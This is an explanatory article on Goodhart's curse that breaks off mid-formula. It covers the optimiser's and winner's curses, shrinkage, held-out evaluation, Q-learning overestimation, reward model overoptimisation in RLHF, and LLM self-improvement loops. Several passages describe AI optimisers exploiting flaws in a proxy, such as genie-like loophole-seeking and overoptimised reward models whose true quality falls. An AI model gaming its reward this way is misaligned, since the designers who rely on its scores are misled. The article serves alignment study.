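# The three levels of Goodhart's curse: why optimising a proxy overestimates value

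## What is Goodhart's curse, and what are its three levels?

Goodhart's curse is the tendency for the option that scores highest on an imperfect measure to be worse than its score suggests. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers want, but the effect also occurs without computers. Suppose a firm has many applicants for one job. It cannot observe in advance how well each would do the work, so it gives them a written test and hires the top scorer. Some applicants are better at the work than their scores suggest, while others scored well partly because they were lucky that day. Lucky applicants are overrepresented among the top scorers because luck helped put them there.

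What the firm wants, good performance in the job, is the *true value*, V. The test score is the *proxy*, U, which the firm optimises in place of V. The *error*, X, is U − V for a given applicant, so U = V + X. Someone who deserves 70 and scores 90 has an error of +20. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the selection favours high U, and in this example the number of applicants tested is a fair measure of it. More applicants mean more chances of a large positive error. If all the applicants were equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of an error) with three applicants and by about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

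### Where the term comes from

The name draws on three older ideas. The best known is Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money, and each tended to choose the definition of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 the relationship between money and national income had broken down for many definitions, and most severely for those the banks had targeted. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a throwaway line, based on only limited observation. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

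In an auction where the prize is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. This is called the winner's curse. In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the pattern in sales of oil leases, and the mathematical model in *On Competitive Bidding* supports their hypothesis and extends it to other cases. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested it on 419 business students, who bid for coins and paper clips sold in lots worth $8.00 each. The students undervalued the lots on average, estimating $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of about two dollars.

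Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a single decision-maker, with no rival bidders, who estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, the chosen alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate. They call this the optimiser's curse and attribute it to selection, not bias in the estimates.

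Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page of the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines the result: "neutrally optimizing" a proxy U of V seeks out places where U diverges upward from V. "Neutrally" means that the optimiser isn't aiming for these errors. It ranks options by U alone and may not represent V at all. But U is the sum of V and the error X, so U can be high because V is high, X is high or both, and ranking by U doesn't distinguish between these cases. Yudkowsky compares the optimiser to a genie that grants a badly worded wish without malice. The genie looks for whatever fits the wording best, and loopholes happen to fit it very well.

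Goodhart's curse combines the optimiser's curse, in which random error alone is enough to make an optimiser overestimate the value of its choice, with Goodhart's law, in which pressure on a measure can ruin a relationship that was sound before. Yudkowsky applied the combination to AI. Designers try to convey V to a system, but their method gives it some U that differs from V in places they have not noticed. A more capable system searches more options, so it has more chances to find those places.

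### The three levels

U can diverge upward from V in several ways, and the remedies differ. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished three mechanisms in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* (2017).

- Level one (regressional): selecting for high U also selects for high X, as with the lucky applicants.
- Level two (extremal): the relation between U and V that holds in ordinary cases fails where U is extreme, as it would if the few people with perfect scores had spent years practising tests and none learning the trade.
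- Level three (adversarial): another agent arranges for high U to serve its own goal instead of V, as an applicant does who wants the salary without the work and buys the questions beforehand.

The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse both belong to level one. Garrabrant regards level three as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, and thinks level two contributes somewhat. Goodhart's own account fits this fairly well. He writes that people under a new form of control usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target, and that the authorities who set it like to be able to report success.

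Garrabrant has since marked the post as deprecated and directs readers to a revised version from December 2017, which has four categories. It keeps the three mechanisms, now called regressional, extremal and adversarial, and adds causal Goodhart, in which someone raises U in a way that does not affect V. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops the four categories further and divides most of them into subtypes. For instance, one extremal subtype covers proxies based on too simple a model of the goal, and another covers proxies that were correct until conditions changed. The paper also notes that the categories often occur together. The three levels are still a useful introduction because each builds on the one before. The first involves only noise, the second adds a relationship that changes with the size of U, and the third adds someone who profits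 from that change.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a proxy has "been Goodharted" may mean any of three things. The first is that the chosen option is worth less than its score. The second is that another available option had a higher V. The third is that less optimisation would have given a better outcome, in which case the firm would have done better to test fewer applicants.

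| Applicant | True value V | Error X | Test score U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +20 | 90 |
| B | 40 | +20 | 60 |
| C | 80 | −25 | 55 |
| D | 30 | −15 | 15 |

The errors add up to zero, so the test is right on average across the group. The firm hires A, expecting 90 and getting 70. The estimate is therefore too high, by 20. The choice is also worse than the best available, since C would have brought 80. (Had C never applied, A would have been the best choice and the estimate would still have been 20 too high, so the first claim does not imply the second either.)

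The third claim is false here. A firm that picked one applicant at random, without testing, would get 55 on average. If it tested two random applicants and hired the better scorer, it would average about 62. Testing three would raise the average to 62.5, and testing all four would raise it to 70. Each extra test improves the expected result, although the score of the person hired is never an accurate forecast. A manager who saw only the gap between 90 and 70 might mistakenly abolish the test.

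Now suppose the other entries stay the same, but A had bought the questions and is really worth 35, with an error of +55. The average result is then about 46 with one applicant drawn at random, 44 with two, 36 with three and 35 with all four. More testing now does harm, because it makes A more likely to be in the group, and A wins whenever present. This is *overoptimisation*, the range in which further gains in U reduce V. The firm sees the same four scores in both cases, so it cannot tell from them which case it is in.

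When a measure ceases to be a good measure, as the usual wording of Goodhart's law puts it, it has become less informative, but V has not necessarily fallen. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove this in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* for a case where V and X both follow bell curves and V varies more than X. As the threshold that U must pass rises, the correlation between U and V among the options that still pass falls towards zero, yet their average V keeps rising without limit. They call this benign Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "strong Goodhart" for the regime in which further optimisation decreases V, which is the third claim, and "weak Goodhart" for the regime in which further optimisation becomes useless.

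### Reward models, best-of-n and KL divergence

Researchers have measured these effects in language models, the programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply and draws one, so its behaviour is a distribution of outputs, and optimising it means shifting that distribution towards better replies. "Better" is difficult to define because V here is how good a reply really is for the person who asked, and there is no formula for that.

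Developers therefore ask people to read two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Many thousands of these comparisons are used to train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict which reply a person would prefer. Given any prompt and reply, the reward model returns a single number, which is U. Calculating U takes very little computation, so developers can score far more replies than people could read, including kinds of reply that nobody compared.

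*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, uses this number to train the language model. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the slightly changed model. *Best-of-n* is simpler and leaves the language model unchanged. It samples n replies to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This is the same procedure as the hiring test, with n as the number of applicants.

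A common yardstick for how far either method has gone is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. If p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to a reply y, and p(y) is its probability after optimisation, then

KL = Σ p(y) · log [ p(y) / p₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all possible replies. The logarithm is positive for replies that have become more probable and negative for those that have become less so, and the optimised model's own probabilities supply the weights. The total is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. For best-of-n there is a short formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Each further nat thus costs nearly three times as many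 samples as the last.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. A model can drift in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Gao et al. advise against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

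The same experiments bear on the three claims. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every output would have cost too much. Its score, the *gold reward*, stood in for V, and smaller reward models trained on its preferences served as proxies. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, so the third claim held in their setting. They also worked out what would happen if only level one were at work. If V and X are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected V always rises with U, though more slowly than U does. The fall must therefore have come from errors of a different shape or from one of the other mechanisms.

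## Why does picking the highest estimate lead to disappointment?

Finance officers tend to distrust the forecasts in investment proposals. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) describes Pruitt and Gitman's 1987 survey of Fortune 500 firms, in which 80% of respondents thought the revenue forecasts were too high. Some 37% believed this was intentional, and 36% attributed it to inexperience.

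In both explanations, the forecasters are at fault. K. C. Brown had published a different explanation in 1974, in a note on capital investment. Firms adopt projects with high estimates and turn down projects with low ones, so the estimates for the adopted projects will look overoptimistic when the results come in, even if every forecaster was honest and competent. Ten years later, Harrison and March described the same effect for decisions in general. They called the difference between a choice's actual and estimated value the "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler acknowledge that both papers described the optimiser's curse before their own.

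### The proof

Suppose a firm must choose one of several options whose true values V are fixed. Their estimates U are unbiased: if the firm could estimate the same option again and again, with fresh noise each time, the errors X would average zero. (In the earlier example of the four applicants, the errors cancelled across the group. Here each applicant's own errors must cancel over many sittings of the test.)

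Let i be the option with the highest estimate, which the firm chooses, and let j be the option that is truly best. The two may differ.

1. Uᵢ ≥ Uⱼ, because i has the highest estimate of all.
2. Vᵢ ≤ Vⱼ, because no option is worth more than j.
3. Therefore Uᵢ − Vᵢ ≥ Uⱼ − Vⱼ. The left side starts from a number at least as large and subtracts one no larger. In other words, Xᵢ ≥ Xⱼ.
4. The average of Xᵢ is therefore at least the average of Xⱼ, which is zero.

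Among the four applicants, A had the highest score and C was the best worker. A's error was +20 and C's was −25, as step 3 requires.

The first three steps hold whatever the errors turn out to be. Only step 4 uses the assumption that estimates are unbiased, and only for option j. The true values alone determine j, so it is the same option whatever the errors are, and its errors average zero. Which option is i depends on the errors, so we can't assume that its errors also average zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed, equally spread or independent.

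According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), the average error of the chosen option is strictly above zero whenever there is a chance of making a wrong choice. More precisely, to account for ties, the average is above zero if some other option sometimes gets a higher estimate than the best one. When this happens, Xᵢ exceeds Xⱼ by at least the gap between the two estimates. Xᵢ is never below Xⱼ, so other cases cannot offset this excess.

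### The size of the overestimate

The earlier figure of 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good options comes from Smith and Winkler's simplest example. All three options are worth zero, and the estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is negative only when all three are, which happens one time in eight. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of $1 million, a firm that picks the highest estimate among three equally good projects should expect the project to fall short of its forecast by about $850,000.

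Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for larger groups: 1.03 for four options, 1.27 for six and 1.54 for ten. He explains the increase using F(v), the probability that a single estimate falls below v. The highest of n independent estimates falls below v only if all of them do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. For example, a single estimate falls below 2 about 97.7% of the time, but ten estimates all fall below 2 only about 79% of the time, and a hundred only about 10% of the time.

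For large n there is a useful approximation. The probability that a bell-curve error exceeds t standard deviations falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among n errors, the largest should lie near the level that only about one of them exceeds, where n · e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives

t ≈ √(2 ln n).

This approximation is somewhat too high, but its relative error shrinks as n grows. It gives 2.1 for ten options, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million, while the exact averages are 1.54, 3.24 and 4.86. The overestimate from picking the highest estimate has no upper limit, but it grows very slowly. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations.

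The same expression is also a ceiling. The chosen option's error cannot be larger than the largest error in the group. For bell-curve errors with a common standard deviation, the largest averages at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations, even if the options have different true values and the errors are correlated. (Heavy-tailed errors can exceed this limit.)

In practice some options are better than others, so Smith and Winkler gave the three options true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ and kept the noise the same. The figures they published in 2006 were wrong because of an error in their simulation, which Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed out. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced the figures in a correction.

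| Separation Δ | Overestimate as first printed | Corrected overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overestimate still shrinks as the options move apart, because the best option wins more often without luck, but it shrinks much more slowly than the first version suggested. At a separation of one standard deviation, nearly two thirds of the original overestimate remains, whereas the old figure implied about a quarter. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

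The table also shows that the size of the overestimate is a poor guide to the quality of the decision. The overestimate is largest in the top row, where all three options are worth the same and no choice can be wrong. At a separation of 1.0 the overestimate is smaller, but the firm misses the best option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 whenever it does. On average, its choice is worth at least 0.27 less than the best option.

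### How unbiased estimates lead to a biased choice

Each estimate can be right on average while the one the firm picks is too high on average. This may still seem odd, because the firm always picks one of those estimates.

In a smaller example from Smith and Winkler, two options, A and B, have the same true value. Each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. This gives four equally likely cases: both estimates are too high, only A's is, only B's is, or both are too low. The firm takes the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they are equal. The estimate it takes is 1 too high in three of the four cases and 1 too low in the fourth, so the overestimate averages 0.5.

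Option A's error averages zero over all four cases. The firm always picks A when only A's estimate is high, never when only B's is, and half the time when they are equal. A's error therefore averages +0.5 when the firm picks A and −0.5 when it doesn't. These averages cancel, as they should for an unbiased estimate, but A's error affects the firm only when it picks A.

"Unbiased" therefore describes the estimate for an option named in advance, not for whichever option scores highest, because the errors help determine which option that is. Smith and Winkler describe this as a problem of conditioning, which means specifying what is taken as known when calculating an average. The estimates are unbiased given the true values. But when the firm decides, it knows only the estimates, so it needs an average that takes those as given.

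People find this sort of reasoning hard even with practice. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) describes an exercise by Samuelson and Bazerman in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any offer at or above it. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average to its owners, and so $75 to the buyer, and they offer something in between. But the owners accept an offer of $60 only if the company is worth at most $60 to them. In those cases it is worth $30 to them on average and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15 on average. Every positive offer loses money on average for the same reason, yet more than 90% of the subjects made one. In a later experiment, 69 business students played 20 rounds with money at stake and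 learned the result after each. Only five had learned to bid a dollar or less by the end.

In that exercise, a well-informed seller determines which companies are for sale, whereas noise in the estimates is enough to cause the optimiser's curse. But the buyer makes the same mistake as the optimiser, by using an average over all companies when only the less valuable ones are for sale at that price.

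Because selection causes the overestimate, a fresh estimate of the chosen option is free of it. Suppose A takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first test's. The new error had no influence on the hiring decision, so it averages zero, and A's second score will be about 70 on average instead of 90. Firms often skip this step and quote the original estimate. *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani et al., 2026) describes the same problem in data analysis, where an analyst uses one model both to choose a policy and to predict how well it will do. The errors that made the policy look attractive then remain in the evaluation.

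Errors that all the options share don't cause this overestimate. In the example of A and B, suppose that both estimates are always too high together or too low together. The firm then picks an estimate that is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the overestimate disappears on average. If instead one estimate is always too high when the other is too low, the firm always picks the one that is too high, and the average overestimate doubles to 1. Real estimates often share some of their error. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. A bad guess makes all the plans look too good or all of them look too bad, but it barely changes their ranking.

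Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart the most fundamental of the four kinds and say that any inexact measure is subject to it. This is true in their model, where the noise differs between options. An error common to every option is an exception, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### What a high score is worth on average

The proof shows that the chosen option's estimate is too high on average, but not how much a firm should discount a particular score of 90. That depends on how much the options differ in true value. If nearly all applicants deserve about 50, a score of 90 is probably mostly luck, but it may well be accurate if many deserve 90.

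Suppose that V follows a bell curve across the options, with mean m and variance Var(V), the variance being the square of the standard deviation. The error X follows its own bell curve with mean zero and variance Var(X), and it is independent of V. Then U = V + X also has mean m, and its variance is Var(V) + Var(X). For options with a given score U,

average V = m + (U − m) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

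The fraction, b, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If an option's score is a certain amount above the mean, its expected value is above the mean by only b times that amount.

To derive the formula, let R = (V − m) − b(U − m), the part of V that the rule leaves unexplained. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they rise and fall together. Since X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is Var(V). The covariance of R with U is therefore Var(V) − b · (Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero by the definition of b. Apart from constants, R and U are weighted sums of V and X, which follow independent bell curves, so zero covariance means that R and U are independent. This means R averages zero whatever the score is, so the average of V at a given score U is m + b(U − m).

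Rasmusen applies the formula to a manager considering new policies. Suppose the policies' true profits average 90 with a standard deviation of 15, and the errors in the staff's estimates also have a standard deviation of 15. The fraction is then one half, so a policy estimated at 110 is worth 100 on average. If the standard deviation of the errors were 40, the fraction would fall to about 0.12, and a policy would need an estimate of 171 to be worth 100 on average.

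With a mean of zero and both variances equal to one, the formula gives an average true value of only 1.5 for options that score 3. The scores are still unbiased, so options worth 3 score 3 on average. An option can score 3 by being worth 2 with an error of +1, or by being worth 4 with an error of −1. These errors are equally likely, but options worth 2 are about 400 times as common as options worth 4.

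This happens even when a firm looks at a single option, because an above-average score is more likely to contain a positive error than a negative one. Rasmusen extends the point beyond bell curves. When true values and errors have symmetric distributions with a single peak, the expected true value lies between the overall average and the estimate. Rasmusen also states that the expected true value always rises with the estimate, which is true for bell curves but can fail when the errors have heavy tails.

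### The best of a million draws

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, Garrabrant illustrates level one with the case just used, where V and X are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Suppose someone draws a million options and keeps the one with the highest U.

The largest of a million draws from a bell curve lies about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The variance of U is two, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the winner's score is about 4.86 × 1.41, or 6.9. By the regression formula, half of this score is V and half is error, about 3.4 each. The highest V among the million is about 4.9, so the winner's V is also about 1.4 below that of the best available option.

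About 290 of the million options have a V above 3.4, so the option with a one-in-a-million score has only about a one-in-3,400 value. Rarity can be compared in this way even when U and V are in different units and neither can be called an overestimate of the other. Garrabrant's revised post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives the example of height and basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

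Choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, even though the highest scores contain the largest errors, because expected V is half of U at every score and so is highest where U is highest. The truly best option has an error of zero on average, so its score is typically around 4.9, and about 290 other options score higher. Aiming for scores near 4.9 to find it would do worse, because nearly all the options with such scores are worth far less, and their V averages only 2.4. *Goodhart Taxonomy* also advises choosing the largest proxy value when only level one is at work, and calls this by far the most benign of the four kinds. The advice assumes that the scores are equally noisy; with unequal noise, a lower but more reliable score can be the better choice.

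Searching more options also helps, as the same calculation shows for smaller numbers of draws.

| Options drawn | Winner's U | Winner's V | Overestimate | Best V available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The overestimate grows with every row, and so does the gap between the winner's V and the best available V. But the winner's V grows too, so a chooser who stopped at a thousand draws to limit the overestimate would give up about 1.1 in true value. In each of the last three rows, the winner's V is about 71% of the best available V, because when the distributions are bell curves, this proportion equals the correlation between U and V, however many options there are.

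Improving the measure can therefore help much more than searching longer. Halving the standard deviation of the error would raise the correlation to 0.89 and the V of the best-scoring option in a million from 3.4 to about 4.35. Reaching that V with the original measure would take more than a billion draws.

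## Can the overestimate be corrected?

The regression formula supplies a correction. In Rasmusen's example, a policy estimated at 110 was worth 100 on average, so the staff could have forecast 100. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting every option in this way before choosing. The firm writes down a *prior*, a distribution that describes how much it expects the true values to vary before it sees any estimates. It also states how noisy each estimate is. Bayes' rule combines these with the estimates to give each option a *posterior mean*, the average of V given the estimates. The firm then picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

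If V and X follow bell curves and the errors are independent, the posterior mean is m + b(U − m), as before, except that each option now has its own b. The noisier the estimate, the smaller b is and the further the estimate moves towards the mean m. This adjustment is called *shrinkage*.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives a short proof that shrinkage removes the average disappointment. Any given set of estimates determines the posterior means, and therefore which option the firm picks. The posterior mean of that option is the average of its V over all the cases that could have produced those estimates, so its true value differs from its posterior mean by zero on average. Since this holds for every possible set of estimates, it also holds overall. Selection doesn't bias the average because the posterior mean is already conditioned on the estimates that determined the selection.

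Shrinkage can also improve the choices. Given the estimates, each option's expected value is its posterior mean, so no rule that uses the same estimates can do better on average than picking the option with the highest posterior mean. Shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, their order stays the same and only the forecast improves.

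### An example with unequal noise

Yudkowsky gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. A firm that picks the option with the highest estimate will pick a bad one about 90% of the time. The highest estimate among the good options is usually around $12. Each bad option has a 63% chance of being estimated below that, so the chance that all five are is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. On average, the winning estimate is about $99, but the firm loses about $17.

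The firm needs a prior to shrink the estimates. Suppose it knows from experience that such options are worth −$5 on average with a standard deviation of $15, which matches these ten. Then b is 225/(225 + 4) for a good option and 225/(225 + 10,000) for a bad one.

| | True value | Standard deviation of error | Highest of five estimates, on average | b | The same after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
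| Good options | $10 | $2 | $12.3 | 0.98 | $12.0 |
| Bad options | −$20 | $100 | $96.3 | 0.02 | −$2.8 |

A bad option would now need a raw estimate of about $770 to win. That is nearly eight standard deviations above its true value, so the firm almost always picks a good one.

The shrunk estimate of $12.0 is still $2 too high. This doesn't contradict the proof, which is about the average over many decisions whose true values vary as the prior describes. These ten options are only one such decision.

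### What if the prior is wrong?

A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjusted values are just new estimates, so the firm still faces the same problem. If the prior and the noise levels are right, the proof rules this out. If they are wrong, how far the objection holds depends on how wrong they are. With a prior twice as wide as it should be (a standard deviation of $30), the firm in Yudkowsky's example would still pick a bad option only about 6% of the time. With a standard deviation of $100, it would do so 84% of the time, hardly better than with no correction. Misjudging the noise has a similar effect. If the firm kept the right prior but thought that the bad options' errors had a standard deviation of $20, it would pick a bad option 79% of the time.

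Very wide priors barely shrink the estimates, though they may seem safe because they express ignorance. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* asks how the posterior means can be free of the overestimate when the raw estimates are almost the same and are not free of it. The posterior means are guaranteed to be free of it only if the true values really do vary as widely as the prior says, and in that case the options are so far apart that noise rarely affects which one wins. People's priors are generally wider than the real spread, so some of the overestimate survives the correction.

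Yudkowsky's own objection is that a search over a very wide space will find whatever flaws the prior and the noise estimates contain. Suppose a firm draws options as in Garrabrant's example, where V and X both have a standard deviation of one, and halves each score to estimate the option's value. This is correct for most of the options, but one in a thousand has errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the firm treats it like the others. A set of ten options has only a 1% chance of including one of these. A set of a million includes about a thousand, and one of them will almost certainly have the highest score. That score will be about 33, so the firm expects a value of about 16. The option is worth about 0.3 on average, while the best-scoring ordinary option would have been worth 3.4.

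*AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out that optimal actions usually lie away from the regions where designers have plenty of data about the true value. The choice of action then depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart. The usual guarantees assume that at least one hypothesis in the prior is exactly true, but the world is more complicated than any prior someone could write down and compute with. Without that assumption, Bayesian estimates can remain too high even after many observations have shown the bias. Demski thinks *calibration* is a better safeguard. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could systematically improve them by raising or lowering all those of a given size. For example,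 a firm may notice from its records that projects forecast to earn 110 usually earn 100. It can then correct the next such forecast without knowing where the error comes from. But records help little with extreme estimates that the firm has rarely seen.

Charity evaluators face this problem in practice. GiveWell, for example, recommends charities partly on their cost-effectiveness. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell research analyst, argues that Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic because any particular prior is hard to defend. One example is treatment for light infections with intestinal worms. Its estimated value comes largely from a study in a very different place, where infections were much heavier. GiveWell uses many discounts and assumptions to extrapolate from that study, but the analyst doubts that even careful people can do this reliably,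 and suggests favouring programmes that look good under several models.

In the comments, one reader replied that it is just as hard to argue against any particular prior. Another pointed out that choosing the option that looks good under the most models has a similar curse, because the winner's count will be partly due to luck. Giving up explicit priors therefore doesn't avoid the selection effect, and makes it harder to estimate. A rough correction is better than none when some estimates are far noisier than others, as the 6% figure above suggests, but it doesn't protect the firm from a noise level it has badly misjudged.

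Data can supply part of the prior. Smith and Winkler also propose a *hierarchical* model, which treats the average value of the options as uncertain and uses the estimates themselves to help determine it. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies the idea to A/B tests, in which a company tries a change on some of its users and launches it if the results look good. The method estimates a common prior from the experiments and gives each experiment its own shrinkage factor. In simulations and tests at Meta, it reduced bias more than existing methods did. A firm considering one unprecedented investment lacks the many comparable experiments that a large technology company can learn from.

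### Choosing with one estimate and reporting another

The other remedy, like giving the applicant a second test, does not require a prior. The firm chooses using one set of estimates, then forecasts using a second set whose errors are independent of the first set's.

Saving data for this forecast makes the choice worse. Suppose a firm measures each of ten options twice, and V and the error in each measurement all have a standard deviation of one. If the firm averages the two measurements and picks the highest result, its choice is worth about 1.26 on average. If it chooses with one measurement and saves the other for the forecast, its choice is worth only about 1.09. Shrinkage would let the firm use both measurements for the choice and still get an accurate forecast, but only with the right prior, which a forecast from held-back data doesn't need.

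Developers of machine learning systems routinely use this remedy. They compare many versions of a model on one set of examples, then measure the winner on a *held-out* set that played no part in the comparison. The held-out score is right on average for the winner, however many versions they compared, but not once they use it to choose between versions. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* says that even conscientious data scientists give in to the temptation to do this, and that the most common practice is to select a model and judge its accuracy by cross-validation on the same data. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and tests on each part a model trained on the rest. Although no model is tested on the data it was trained on, the best of many cross-validation scores is still a maximum of noisy estimates.

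### Overestimation in Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. One classic method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and the best actions after that. When the program takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, it moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

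where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available next and γ is a number below one that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum is the source of the trouble. Even if every Q(s′, a′) is unbiased, the highest of them is too high on average.

In a one-off decision the overestimate would go no further, but in Q-learning the inflated value becomes part of the estimate for the previous situation, which then enters another maximum. If γ is 0.9 and each maximum adds an overestimate of 0.5, the bias builds up to 4.5. Thrun and Schwartz were the first to identify the problem, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the overestimate in a simple test problem. The bound applies to any exploration method that tries every action often enough, and it rises with the number of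 actions and the variance of the rewards, as expected from the optimiser's curse.

*Double Q-learning* (Hado van Hasselt, 2010) uses one set of estimates to choose an action and another to evaluate it. The program keeps two sets, A and B, and uses each experience to update one of them, picked at random. To update A, it finds the best next action according to A but takes the value of that action from B. If A picked the action because it overestimated its value by chance, B will not tend to have the same error, because it was updated from different experiences. Van Hasselt proved that this method still converges to the best policy, and found that it performed well in some settings where ordinary Q-learning did very poorly.

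The double estimate can be too low for the highest available value. It is right on average for the action that A picks, but that action isn't always the best one. In the earlier example of three options one standard deviation apart, the chooser missed the best option 27% of the time, so the double estimate would be at least 0.27 standard deviations too low on average.

In 2016 van Hasselt, Guez and Silver extended the idea to deep Q-networks (DQN), which use a neural network to estimate Q. They showed that DQNs trained to play Atari video games could substantially overestimate the value of their moves. Their Double DQN picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the *target network*, an older copy. The two networks' estimates are not independent, because the networks share a training history up to the point of copying. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the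 correction as partial, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that some estimation error remains. Several later methods allow a bias towards underestimation instead. For example, TD3 trains two networks to estimate values and uses the lower estimate, and Maxmin DQN uses the lowest from a larger group.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Developers now use language models to improve AI systems automatically. A model proposes a change to its own instructions, tools or code, and a program keeps the change if it raises the score on a set of test questions. The set is usually small, and the program reuses it many times. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Litao Hu and Yutong Tang, 2026) measures how far the resulting scores can be trusted.

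In Hu and Tang's main experiments, small Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) rewrote the instruction they received with each question. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by what the customer wants (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the model saw its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four new versions. A program scored these on a *selection set* of 16, 64 or 256 questions and replaced the current instruction if the best new version scored higher, a rule that Hu and Tang call greedy acceptance. They also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions that were never used in this process. With a selection set of 16 questions, one extra correct answer adds more than six percentage points to the score, so luck can affect the score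 considerably.

Their selection model extends the regression formula. Let V be the true gain of a new version over the current instruction and U its measured gain. The error has two parts:

U = V + c + η.

All the new versions in a generation share c, because the program compares them with the same current instruction. If that instruction was unlucky on these questions, every rewrite looks better than it is. The other part, η, differs from one version to the next. Only η can affect which version wins, so the shrinkage fraction is b = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(η)). If the questions are fresh, c averages zero, and the measured gain of the best of K versions is too high by an average of

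(1 − b) · κ · √(Var(V) + Var(η)),

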